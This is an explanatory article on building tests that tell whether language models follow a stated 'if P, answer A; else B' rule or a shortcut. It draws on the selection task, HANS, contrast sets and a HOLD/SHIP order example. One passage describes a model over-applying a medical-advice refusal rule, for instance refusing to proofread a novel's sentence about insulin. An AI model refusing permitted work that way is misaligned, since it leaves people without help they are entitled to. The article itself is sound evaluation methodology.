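# Testing whether language models follow a stated conditional rule or a shortcut: how to build the tasks and read the results

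## Why a correct answer does not show that the rule was followed

Prompts for language models often include a conditional rule, which is an instruction of the form "if P, answer A; otherwise answer B." For example, a company might tell a model that checks its invoices, "If the total is over 500, answer HOLD; otherwise answer PAY." The condition is the part of the rule that can be tested, here "the total is over 500". The gold answer is the answer the rule requires when applied correctly.

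A model can give the gold answer without comparing the total with 500. Expensive invoices tend to have many lines, so a model that answers HOLD to long invoices and PAY to short ones will usually be right. Counting lines is a heuristic, or shortcut, which is a simpler way of answering that agrees with the rule on some inputs but not all. An item is an agreement item if the rule and a given heuristic lead to the same answer, and a conflict item if they lead to different answers.

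| Invoice | Total | Gold answer | Answer from counting lines | Type of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 lines of office furniture | 840 | HOLD | HOLD | agreement |
| 2 lines of printer paper | 60 | PAY | PAY | agreement |
| 1 line, a laptop | 1,150 | HOLD | PAY | conflict |
| 14 lines of stationery | 95 | PAY | HOLD | conflict |

Suppose 95 of every 100 invoices are agreement items. A model that only counts lines scores 95%. A model that applies the rule but makes a mistake on one invoice in twenty also scores 95%, so the overall score can't distinguish the two. On the conflict items alone, the model that applies the rule still scores about 95%, while the model that counts lines scores zero.

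An observation favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Suppose the model that applies the rule and the line counter each slip once in twenty items. Each then has a 95% chance of answering an agreement item correctly, so the ratio of their chances is 1, and it stays 1 even after a thousand correct answers. On a conflict item, the model that applies the rule has a 95% chance of being correct and the line counter has a 5% chance, a ratio of 19 to 1. Three correct answers to independent conflict items bring the ratio to almost 7,000 to 1.

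An item is a conflict item only relative to a particular heuristic. The laptop invoice distinguishes a model that follows the rule from one that counts lines, but not from one that answers HOLD whenever the invoice names an expensive kind of product.

### The selection task

Psychologists ran into this problem with human subjects long before anyone tested a language model. In the 1960s Peter Wason devised the selection task. The experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and states a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The subject must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule allows a consonant on the other side.

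Only five of the 128 students to whom Wason first posed the problem answered correctly, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021). Another 46% wanted to turn over A and 4, and 33% wanted to turn over only A.

People may often choose A and 4 because they look for cards that would confirm the rule. Another explanation is that they pick the cards the rule mentions, a vowel and an even number, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. Both explanations predict the same two cards under Wason's original wording, so the original task cannot separate them. Evans and Lynch (1973), in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task*, separated them by putting "not" into the rule. If the rule is "if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other", a person who matches words still picks A and 4, but a person who seeks confirmation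 picks A and 7. The correct choice is now A and 4, since a vowel with an even number behind it would break the new rule, so a person who only matches words gets the right answer.

Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, ran this comparison online with several hundred people per rule, each of whom saw a single problem. With a rule of the form "if A, then 3", 12 of 336 people (under 4%) chose the correct pair of cards, and 105 chose the two cards that the rule named. With "if A, then not 3", 124 of 300 (41%) chose the correct pair, and only 10 chose the pair that would confirm the rule. Matching explains this increase more simply than better logic does, because the two cards named in the second rule are also the correct ones, which makes the problem an agreement item.

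Conflict items can show which pattern the answers follow, but more than one mental process may produce the same pattern. Stahl and colleagues argue against the idea that people choose the matching cards simply because each named card catches the eye, since the extra choices of the 3 card came mostly from people who also chose the A. In the model that fitted their data best, a negation prompts some people to test the opposite rule, "if A, then 3", and look for cards that would confirm it.

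The rule's content also affects how often people choose correctly. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and compared the four most commonly reported choices. The correct pair made up 19% of these choices for abstract rules like Wason's, 29% for everyday rules and 64% for deontic rules, which concern what people must or may do ("if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19"). The matching pair made up 39% for abstract rules and 19% for deontic rules. The deontic versions also ask who might be breaking the rule rather than whether the rule is true, so these differences may not be due to content alone. But anyone who knows about drinking ages can find the likely offenders without working through the conditional, so success with the beer rule is weaker evidence of reasoning from the stated rule than success with the vowel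 rule.

Researchers can overlook a rival explanation of this kind for years. When people are told to ignore logic and rate how believable a conclusion is, they still give higher ratings if the argument is logically valid. A number of psychologists took this as a sign of intuitive logic. Their experiments included items on which validity and belief conflicted, but Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, point out that in the usual materials the valid arguments also repeat the wording of their premises, while the invalid ones do not. An earlier experiment by Ghasemi and others broke that link with arguments such as "If the tumor disappears, then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumor disappeared," which is invalid even though its parts match. Participants favored such arguments over equally invalid ones whose parts did not match,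 as one would expect if matching had produced the earlier results.

### Language models and the four cards

Researchers began giving selection tasks to language models in the early 2020s. The first results are out of date because those models were far weaker than the models of 2026, but the designs are still instructive.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers from published examples. Some rules were realistic (passengers leaving the country must have shown a passport), some were arbitrary (cards with a plural word have a positive emotion) and some used invented words. The models, which included Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and the human participants all had to choose exactly two cards. All the models did better on realistic rules than on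 arbitrary ones, although for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. Their mistakes differed somewhat from those of people, who leaned toward the matching pair. The models made fewer matching errors and more often picked the card on which the if-part was false.

Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, compared familiar, unfamiliar and shuffled rules. One familiar rule was "if the customer is over 25 they can drive a rental car". An unfamiliar version required customers over 25 to be in elementary school. A shuffled version swapped the two halves of the familiar rule to give "if the customer can drive a rental car they must be over 25". Shuffling is the most useful change because it keeps nearly all the words but changes what the rule means. By the usual scoring, the correct cards are "27 years old" and "riding the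 bus" for the familiar rule, and "15 years old" and "driving rental car" for the shuffled one. A model that reacts only to the words will pick the same pair both times, so it can be right at most once.

The four main models, each with about 7 billion parameters, solved roughly 30% of the ordinary social rules. Choosing a pair of cards at random would solve one in six, and people solve about 70%. Accuracy dropped when the social rules were shuffled, but familiarity made no detectable difference. Flaws in the test materials may have caused some of the errors. For example, a 27-year-old on a bus does not violate the rule that people over 25 *can* drive a rental car, so it was reasonable for a model not to choose the bus card.

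Results had changed considerably by 2026. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 selection problems. Half of the rules were deontic and half arbitrary, with negations placed as in the Evans and Lynch design. Without worked examples, gpt-oss-120b solved all the deontic problems and Qwen 3 32B solved 98.8%. On arbitrary rules, they solved 70% and 60%, respectively. Every model did better on deontic rules, by 5 to 41 percentage points.

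The negations also showed that some of these models were matching. On deontic rules, Llama 3.3 70B chose the card that could reveal a violation every time the rule named what was on that card, but only 47.5% of the time when it did not. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 92.5% and 47.5%. A test that used only rules with a negated then-part would have made both models seem to understand almost perfectly what falsifies a rule. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 32B showed no such gap on deontic rules. On arbitrary rules, the wrong cards they chose tended to be ones the rule did not name, so matching is a poor explanation of those errors.

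### HANS and accuracy below chance

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that is the best-known early use of conflict items in language processing. HANS tests natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that every main word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A system that only matched words would also wrongly accept "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailing the same hypothesis.

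McCoy and colleagues named three heuristics in advance:

- *Lexical overlap*: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- *Subsequence*: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- *Constituent*: assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

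Each heuristic in the list is a special case of the one above it. The researchers had good reason to suspect all three. In MNLI, the large collection of labeled sentence pairs on which developers trained such systems, 2,158 examples supported the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradicted it. For the constituent heuristic, the counts were 1,004 and 58. A system that learned either shortcut would therefore have made few errors because of it during training.

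For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 overall. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly act on any other, because a pair like "the student read the book" and "the book read the student" would have let a system answer by spotting the absurd sentence. They also made sure that no example written for the lexical overlap heuristic fit the subsequence or constituent heuristic.

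They then trained four systems on MNLI and tested them. The strongest was BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four were close to perfect when the heuristic gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing at random would score 50%.

Accuracy far below chance is more informative than accuracy that is merely low. A system that finds the sentences too hard ends up guessing. On 1,000 two-way items, it will get about 500 right, give or take 16 or so, and will practically never get as few as 100. To be wrong nine times in ten, a system has to pick up something in the sentences that reliably tracks the correct answer and then answer the other way. A heuristic does this if the tester has built the items so that it fails on every one. The earlier selection-task scores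 are much harder to interpret because they were only a little above one in six, which is close to what guessing would produce.

A system's score on each half of the test matters just as much. HANS contains equal numbers of agreement and conflict items, so a system that always follows the heuristics scores 50% overall, the same as random guessing would on average.

In HANS, the correct answer is "entailment" for every agreement item and "non-entailment" for every conflict item. A system that always answered "entailment" would therefore also score near 100% on the agreement items and near zero on the conflict items, without using any heuristic about words or grammar. Those two scores alone cannot rule this out, but the MNLI scores can, because MNLI has three labels and a constant answer would be right only about a third of the time. BERT's errors were also uneven in a way that a constant answer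 would not produce. It scored 0% when subject and object swapped places ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), 39% on certain sentences with "and", and 49% on clauses that follow "if" and similar words. McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the systems behaved consistently with the heuristics.

The items do not seem to have been too difficult. Paid online workers found HANS hard, getting 76% of a sample right, but three linguists got 97%. The online workers were about equally accurate on both halves, at 75% and 77%, so their errors were not concentrated where the heuristics fail.

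### Stated and unstated rules

HANS tests an implicit rule. BERT was not given a definition of entailment and had to learn it from labeled examples, most of which fit the shortcut as well as the rule. A failure therefore does not show whether the system was unable to learn the rule or the examples never made it clear. McCoy and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, partly because the same architectures did much better after retraining on HANS-like examples. Rules can also be implicit in another way, as constraints that nobody writes down but a sensible reader would supply.

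With an explicit rule, the prompt contains the condition and both answers, so that excuse largely disappears. The selection task is an intermediate case. It states a rule but requires identifying which evidence could refute it, which is harder than carrying it out. Most people who fail the task do turn over the A card, so they can reason from a condition that holds to what should follow. Poor results on the four-card task therefore don't prove that a person or a model would fail to follow a plain instruction.

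However, a model may not use a rule even when the task states it. *Absurd World* (2026) tests models on small tasks that spell out every rule, and reports failures specifically when a stated rule contradicts what a model has learned to expect.

Organizations also rely on explicit rules. *Test, then Route* (2026) describes "if P, then A, else B" as the minimal form of conditional instructions in real prompts. Its example is a rule to refuse requests for medical advice and answer everything else. The obvious shortcut is to refuse whenever medical words appear. A model that takes this shortcut will refuse to proofread a novelist's sentence about insulin, which is over-application (giving A when P is false). The same model may tell someone how many of "the little white ones" are safe to take with wine, because the question contains no clinical term. This is under-application (failing to give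 A when P is true).

Routing rules have the same weakness. If a help desk's model must send disputed charges to the billing team and everything else to general support, it can usually choose correctly by looking for the word "invoice", but it will send a customer who writes "you took my money twice" to general support. With approval limits, people also adapt to the shortcut. Once employees notice that short invoices are approved, someone can put a 5,000 purchase on a single line, and the model's accuracy on the rest of the month's invoices will be as high as before.

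## Writing the rule and listing the shortcuts it must be told apart from

A tester has to know which heuristics to rule out before writing any conflict items. The work can go in four steps:

1. Choose a rule whose gold answer a short program can compute.
2. List the rival heuristics that a model might use instead of the rule.
3. Divide the possible inputs into kinds, and work out what answer the rule and each rival give on every kind.
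4. Keep the kinds that separate the rule from its rivals, and write items of those kinds.

If a program applies the rule to produce the gold answers, nobody has to judge them one by one. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a program that labels payment requests this way. The gold answer is to release the payment if the request is "within the deadline" and to deny it if that clause is changed to "past the deadline".

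A program can't easily tell whether a finished text sounds alarming. You can avoid this problem by choosing the features first and then assembling a text that has them. For *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) built 300 emergency-room notes this way from clinical signs and neutral filler. A third of the notes also contained an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value. The program that assembled the notes recorded where it put each sentence, so Delaunay could later check which ones had influenced a model.

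### What counts as a heuristic

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give a formal definition. They asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Let *g* be the correct rule for comparing two quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and let *f* be a rule built on a simple cue. Then *f* is a heuristic if

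∃(*q*₁, *q*₂) such that *f*(*q*₁, *q*₂) ≠ *g*(*q*₁, *q*₂),

that is, if there is at least one pair of quantities on which the two rules disagree. "Pick the larger number" is a heuristic because it picks 110 cm over 1.2 m. "Pick the larger unit" gets that pair right but fails on 300 cm and 1.2 m. Converting both quantities to meters and comparing them is never wrong, so it is not a heuristic.

A rule is a heuristic if it disagrees with the stated rule on even one input, so a heuristic can be right 99% of the time. Whether a rule is a heuristic also depends on the domain, the full range of inputs under consideration. If every quantity in a test were in centimeters, picking the larger number would always be correct, and you couldn't tell from a model's answers whether it was ignoring the units.

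The definition depends only on the task, so a tester can list heuristics before running any model. Sasaki and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that identified heuristics from the activity of individual neurons. They began with the two numbers and two units that determine the answer, and combined number with number, unit with unit, and each number with its own unit. They added surface cues, such as the first digit, the number of digits, and familiar pairs of units ("if it's cm against m, pick the one in m"). They also made coarse and fine versions of the cues, since a model might encode only which number is larger, or also by how much. The models' answers followed some of these cues more closely than they followed the exact comparison.

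### The HOLD and SHIP rule

Suppose an online shop gives a model this rule: "If the total is over 500 and the customer is not verified, answer HOLD; otherwise answer SHIP." As a program, the rule is one line:

`"HOLD" if total > 500 and not verified else "SHIP"`

Each order also includes a note from the customer, which may be calm ("Please ring the bell") or alarming ("URGENT!! My last parcel was stolen"). The note isn't part of the rule, so it should make no difference.

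Four shortcuts are easy to think of. A model might answer HOLD whenever the total is over 500 ("amount only"), whenever the customer is unverified ("unverified only"), or whenever the note is alarming ("alarming wording"). It might also answer SHIP every time ("always SHIP"). These three yes/no features give eight kinds of order. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Kind | Over 500 | Unverified | Alarming note | Gold answer | Amount only | Unverified only | Always SHIP | Alarming wording |
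|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD | **SHIP** | HOLD |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | HOLD | HOLD | HOLD | **SHIP** | **SHIP** |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | SHIP | **HOLD** | SHIP | SHIP | **HOLD** |
| 4 | yes | no | no | SHIP | **HOLD** | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | SHIP | SHIP | **HOLD** | SHIP | **HOLD** |
| 6 | no | yes | no | SHIP | SHIP | **HOLD** | SHIP | SHIP |
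| 7 | no | no | yes | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP | **HOLD** |
| 8 | no | no | no | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP | SHIP |
| Score, all kinds equally common | | | | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

A heuristic's expected score is the share of items on which it agrees with the rule. If *p*ₖ is the share of items of kind *k*, the score is the sum of *p*ₖ over the kinds where the heuristic gives the gold answer. With eight equally common kinds, "amount only" is wrong on two and scores 6/8, or 75%. "Always SHIP" also scores 75%, without using any information from the order.

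These scores depend heavily on the mix of items. Suppose 10% of a real shop's orders are over 500, 10% come from unverified customers, and the two are independent. Only 1% of orders should then be HOLD, so "always SHIP" scores 99%, while "amount only" and "unverified only" each score 91%. Many testers would balance the gold answers so that half are HOLD and half are SHIP. Here, that lowers "always SHIP" from 99% to 50%, but it raises "amount only" and "unverified only" from 91% to 95%, because both get every HOLD order right and there are now more of those.

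Calculating these scores in advance is useful because a model's score sometimes matches one exactly. Delaunay's notes described 100 patients who needed immediate care, 100 urgent cases and 100 non-urgent ones. When the question was "Does the patient require immediate care?", with "yes" correct only for the first group, five model configurations scored exactly 0.667. Delaunay lists the answers by group for three of them (Tev1-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B), and all three answered yes for every immediate and urgent patient and no for the rest, which gives 200 correct answers out of 300. A model that answered no for every patient would also have scored 0.667, so the breakdown by group was needed to identify the shortcut.

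These errors are understandable, since many people would say that an urgent patient needs immediate care. When Delaunay changed the question from urgent or non-urgent care to "immediate life-saving resuscitation", the same three configurations scored between 84% and 89%. If the program uses a boundary that the prompt never states, the test measures how well the model infers the boundary the tester intended.

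### The smallest set that defeats all four rivals

Suppose a tester writes 200 orders with high totals from verified customers (kinds 3 and 4) to check whether a model uses only the amount. A model that uses "amount only" gets all of them wrong, as intended. But the gold answer is always SHIP, so a model that always answers SHIP gets 100%, and so does one that uses "unverified only".

The table shows how many kinds a better test needs. "Always SHIP" fails only on kinds 1 and 2, "amount only" only on 3 and 4, and "unverified only" only on 5 and 6. These pairs don't overlap, so the test needs at least one kind from each, or three in all. Three orders with the same calm note are enough:

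- Total 820, customer not verified: HOLD
- Total 820, customer verified: SHIP
- Total 140, customer not verified: SHIP

The "alarming wording" shortcut also fails here, because it gives the same answer to all three orders. It would still fail if all three notes were alarming.

Using the same note for all three orders is safer than choosing notes that suggest the wrong answers. If the notes are identical, no rule based only on the note can get all three orders right. Pairing a calm note with the HOLD order and alarming notes with the two SHIP orders would catch a model that answers HOLD when the note is alarming, but a model could still get all three right by answering HOLD whenever the note is calm.

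The three orders should count as one unit, a triple, which a model passes only by answering all three correctly. If each order were scored separately, "amount only", "unverified only" and "always SHIP" would each get two out of three, but all four rivals get zero when scored on triples. Occasional slips change this only a little. A model that applies the rule but errs at random on 5% of orders passes 86% of triples (0.95³), and one that uses "amount only" but departs from it at random on 5% of orders passes 4.5%. A model that guesses at random passes at most 15%, which it reaches by guessing HOLD a third of the time.

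Software engineers use the same three cases to test programs. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains a standard for the most safety-critical aircraft software. Under this standard, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. When "and" joins *n* conditions, this takes *n* + 1 cases: one where all of them hold, and one for each condition where only that condition fails. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ cases. The tutorial mentions real aircraft code with 36 or more conditions in one expression. For 36 conditions joined by "and", the shorter method needs 37 tests, while trying every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second.

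Engineers can read the code and see that it contains an "and", but a tester who sees only a model's answers can't assume this. A model that answered HOLD whenever the two features matched (both present or both absent) would pass the triple, and only a low total from a verified customer would expose it. There are 256 ways to assign HOLD or SHIP to the eight kinds, and 32 of them pass the triple. Most of the 32 are too odd to worry about, but one is quite plausible: apply the rule correctly, and also hold any order with an alarming note. Only a triple with alarming notes can detect this. It is therefore a good idea to run the triple with both sorts of note and to add the low, verified order to each, which covers all eight kinds.

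Even eight kinds are not enough if a model adds up the evidence instead of checking each condition. Sasaki and colleagues describe models' preferences as a weighted sum of cues. A model might divide the total by 500, add 1 if the customer is unverified, and answer HOLD if the result is over 2. The three orders above would get 2.64, 1.64 and 1.28, so this model would pass the triple. It would be wrong only when a verified customer spends more than 1,000, so a few very large orders from verified customers would reveal the shortcut.

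### Choosing the kind of condition

"Over 500 and not verified" combines a threshold with an "and". Other conditions make other shortcuts easier to detect.

| Condition | Example | Useful test items | Rivals they expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | HOLD if the total is over 500 | totals of 499, 500 and 501 | "500 or more"; a different cut-off |
| Set membership | HOLD if the warehouse is K, R or T | K, R, T, and letters between them such as M and S | "late in the alphabet"; remembering only one member |
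| And | HOLD if over 500 and unverified | both; each alone | one condition only |
| Or | HOLD if over 500 or unverified | neither; each alone; both | one condition only; "exactly one of the two" |
| Exception | HOLD if over 500, unless it is a replacement | a 900 order that is a replacement, and one that is not | ignoring the exception |
| Precedence | Use the first line that applies: replacements, SHIP; totals over 500, HOLD; all others, SHIP | a replacement costing 900 | the last line that applies; the more cautious line |

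Thresholds are the easiest conditions to generate in bulk, but poorly chosen test numbers can miss a wrong cut-off. Hayhurst and colleagues describe software that should react above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 would pass even if the programmer had set the cut-off at 10,000, while tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would locate it exactly. With a language model, though, a mistake at 501 may only mean that it compares close numbers badly. It makes sense to keep the totals in the triples well away from 500 and to test the boundary separately.

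A set-membership rule helps a tester rule out the shortcut "more means yes". *Test, then Route* includes a rule that applies to 2, 3, 5 and 7. Since 4 and 6 fall between them, no single cut-off gives the right answers. But these are all the primes below 10, so a model that tested for primes would be right on every one-digit number. An arbitrary set of letters avoids this problem. Another condition in the same study is whether a word begins with a vowel, which is unrelated to the word's meaning.

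Tests of "and" and "or" rules need cases where only some of the conditions hold, because knowing which facts matter does not reveal how they combine. Delaunay asked four models to predict how a smaller model would respond to notes containing code words, without showing them the smaller model's rule. When the rule required two code words and the note contained only one, the predictors treated "and" as "or", and each was right on at most one of ten notes, even when told how much each word had influenced the smaller model. After learning how the words combined, two of the four got nine or ten right. Hayhurst and colleagues similarly warn that tests can't distinguish "or" from "exactly one of the two" unless they include a case where both conditions hold.

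A rule written with "and" can also be written with "unless". "HOLD if the total is over 500, unless the customer is verified" gives the same answers as the original rule in all eight rows of the table. The likely mistake is different, though, because a model may apply the main clause without the exception.

Rules with an order of precedence test whether a model follows the order or only identifies which lines apply. The informative items are those where two lines apply and give different answers. For a replacement costing 900, the rule in the table gives SHIP. The shortcut "use the last line that applies" gives HOLD if the catch-all doesn't count, and so does the shortcut "when in doubt, be cautious". If the HOLD line is moved to the top, the last line that applies gives SHIP and caution still gives HOLD, so the two shortcuts can be told apart.

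Precedence also makes some items useless for testing later lines. If replacements always ship, the answer for a replacement can't show whether the model would have checked the total. Hayhurst and colleagues call such tests masked and don't count them as evidence about the hidden condition. Masking also occurs in the HOLD/SHIP rule. Once the customer is verified, changing the total from 820 to 140 should not change the answer, so only orders from unverified customers can show whether a model responds correctly to the total.

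### Where rival heuristics come from

The most obvious shortcuts come from the rule itself. For a rule that requires two conditions, a tester should consider the first condition alone, the second alone, and "either one" in place of "both". The triple distinguishes all three from the full rule.

A model may also react to trigger words, such as "fraud", "urgent" or "unverified", wherever they appear. Delaunay tests for this shortcut with irrelevant but alarming sentences, such as one saying that the patient's family is very worried. A model may turn out not to use a listed shortcut. In Tev1-0.8B, the smallest model with over half a billion parameters that Delaunay examined this way, words from the alarming sentences made up 12% to 19% of the most influential words, less than the 25% expected by chance.

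A model may also use world knowledge instead of the stated rule. It may treat a 6,000 laptop order as suspicious but not a 600 grocery order, whatever the threshold. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tested models on formal rules that gave familiar programming symbols new meanings, and found that the models relied on the usual meanings. Asking a model to repeat the rule is not a good check of whether it follows the rule, since earlier work cited in *Absurd World* found that models can state a rule correctly and then break it. A tester can either use invented products and codes, so that world knowledge doesn't suggest an answer, or choose cases where world knowledge suggests the wrong one.

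A related shortcut is to give the usual answer for that type of task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small models familiar tasks with an instruction to depart from the normal goal in a specific way, and counted how often they gave the normal answer anyway. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes similar problems, on which a model may use a standard method because its training data linked that method to that type of problem. The choice of answer words can encourage this shortcut. HOLD sounds like the right response to anything suspicious, whereas "dog" and "cat", the answers in *Test, then Route*, have no natural connection to whether a number is over 5.

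Some models favor one answer whatever the input, often the more cautious one. On a sample of HANS in which half the correct answers were "entailment", Delaunay found that Gemma4-8B answered "entailment" only 22% of the time when it had to reply in a structured format. A constant answer can do surprisingly well on published tests. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service tasks with written policies, and sometimes the right outcome is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

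The scoring program can also produce a constant answer. Delaunay set a limit on how long Qwen3.5-4B could reason about whether a message was an attack, and counted unfinished replies as "harmless". Of the 63 replies that hit the limit, 59 concerned real attacks. In a HOLD/SHIP test, counting missing answers as SHIP would create the same problem.

If the prompt contains examples or earlier answers, a model may continue their pattern. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to give a certain kind of reply, then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had done something else. When the instruction was to repeat a fixed word or phrase, only six of the models still obeyed more than half the time after three such turns. Averaged over all the lengths tested, obedience ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models obeyed more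 often when the instruction called for longer and more varied replies. In a follow-up with three models, the earlier turns disrupted sorting questions into "science" or "humanities" about as much as repeating a fixed phrase, which suggests that one-word answers like HOLD and SHIP are especially vulnerable. Letting a model reason first helped a great deal, raising Hermes-4 70B's obedience with fixed replies from 2% to 68%.

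Those earlier turns openly contradicted the instruction. Worked examples in a test of a conditional rule normally agree with the rule, but they can still suggest a shortcut. If every HOLD example has an alarming note, the examples fit "answer HOLD when the wording is alarming" as well as they fit the rule. Covering all eight kinds fixes this, but a model could then work out the answers from the examples without using the stated rule. It is usually simplest to give no examples.

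Finally, a model may favor an answer because of where it appears. When Delaunay shuffled the order of the options, Tev1-0.8B changed 9.8% of its answers and Tev1-4B changed 2.9%. Sasaki and colleagues swapped the two quantities in 5,000 questions, and Qwen3-4B-Base picked the same quantity both times in 93.9% of them. In a HOLD/SHIP task, half the prompts should end with "Answer HOLD or SHIP" and half with "Answer SHIP or HOLD".

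Adding a yes/no feature for each new rival would double the number of kinds every time. It is easier to keep the extra features the same within a triple and vary them between triples, so that each value appears equally often with every combination of amount and verification. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) similarly controlled for a shortcut based on whether the final answer came at an odd or even position in the model's written working. The generator selected examples so that the same final value occurred at both odd and even positions, so the shortcut's answer could not be predicted from the value alone.

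## Changing one fact so that the correct answer flips

Two of the orders in the HOLD/SHIP triple differ only in whether the customer is verified. Each order totals 820 and carries the same note, but the gold answer is HOLD for the unverified customer and SHIP for the verified one. A fact pair is two items like these, which share a rule and differ in one fact that reverses the gold answer.

A heuristic that ignores the changed fact has the same information both times. It gives the same answer twice and is right exactly once, so it gets half the items and none of the pairs. This holds for every such heuristic, including those the tester never thought to list. A heuristic that relies on the changed fact alone still passes, so a rule with two conditions needs a pair for each of them:

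| What the model uses | Customer changes from unverified to verified (total 820) | Total changes from 820 to 140 (customer unverified) |
|---|---|---|
| The stated rule | HOLD, SHIP | HOLD, SHIP |
| Amount only | HOLD, **HOLD** | HOLD, SHIP |
| Unverified only | HOLD, SHIP | HOLD, **HOLD** |
| Always SHIP | **SHIP**, SHIP | **SHIP**, SHIP |

Passing both pairs shows that the model responds to both facts, though it might have held such orders without any rule in the prompt.

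### Contrast sets and edited reviews

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that a single change of sound can change a word's meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a general method for testing language systems. They start from an existing test item *x* and collect items *x*′ that lie close to it, usually with a different correct label. If *d* measures the distance between two texts, a contrast set is a sample from

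{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where *y*′ is the correct label for *x*′. In practice the researchers relied on expert judgment instead of a numerical distance. A system is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every item in it correctly.

Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which change the input so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the edits, because the items would then reflect that model's quirks.

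"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it classified both versions of a review correctly 77.8% of the time. People scored about 94% on both sets, so BERT's drop was not simply due to the edited reviews being harder to read.

A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, showed the clearest case of a fixed preference. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs. It seems to have relied on the words before the phrase, and its answer almost never changed when the phrase itself changed.

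In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to edit negative film reviews to make them positive, and the reverse, while keeping them coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One edit turned "worst" into "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars into 8. A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but 55.7% on edited ones, not much better than guessing. Trained on both kinds together, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. BERT did better than the small network on the edited reviews.

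However, people disagree about what the smallest edit is. Kaushik and colleagues compared the edits that two workers made to each review. Of the positions that either worker changed, only about a quarter were changed by both, and in the longest reviews only 16% were. A tester can avoid this problem by building items from separate fields, such as a total and a verification status, so that a program can change one field and leave the rest alone.

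### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread widely online that asked whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away if you want to wash your car. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports the results when the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. On a single try, 42 recommended walking. In a second test with ten tries, only five models recommended driving every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

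Models gave some of the correct answers for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten later tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. A model could also answer "drive" because it tends to recommend the more thorough option, and nobody can tell from the car-wash question alone whether it did.

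In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the question into a large paired test, mainly to see whether a model's answer changes when the hidden requirement is removed. They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers to see how models' preferences changed with distance.

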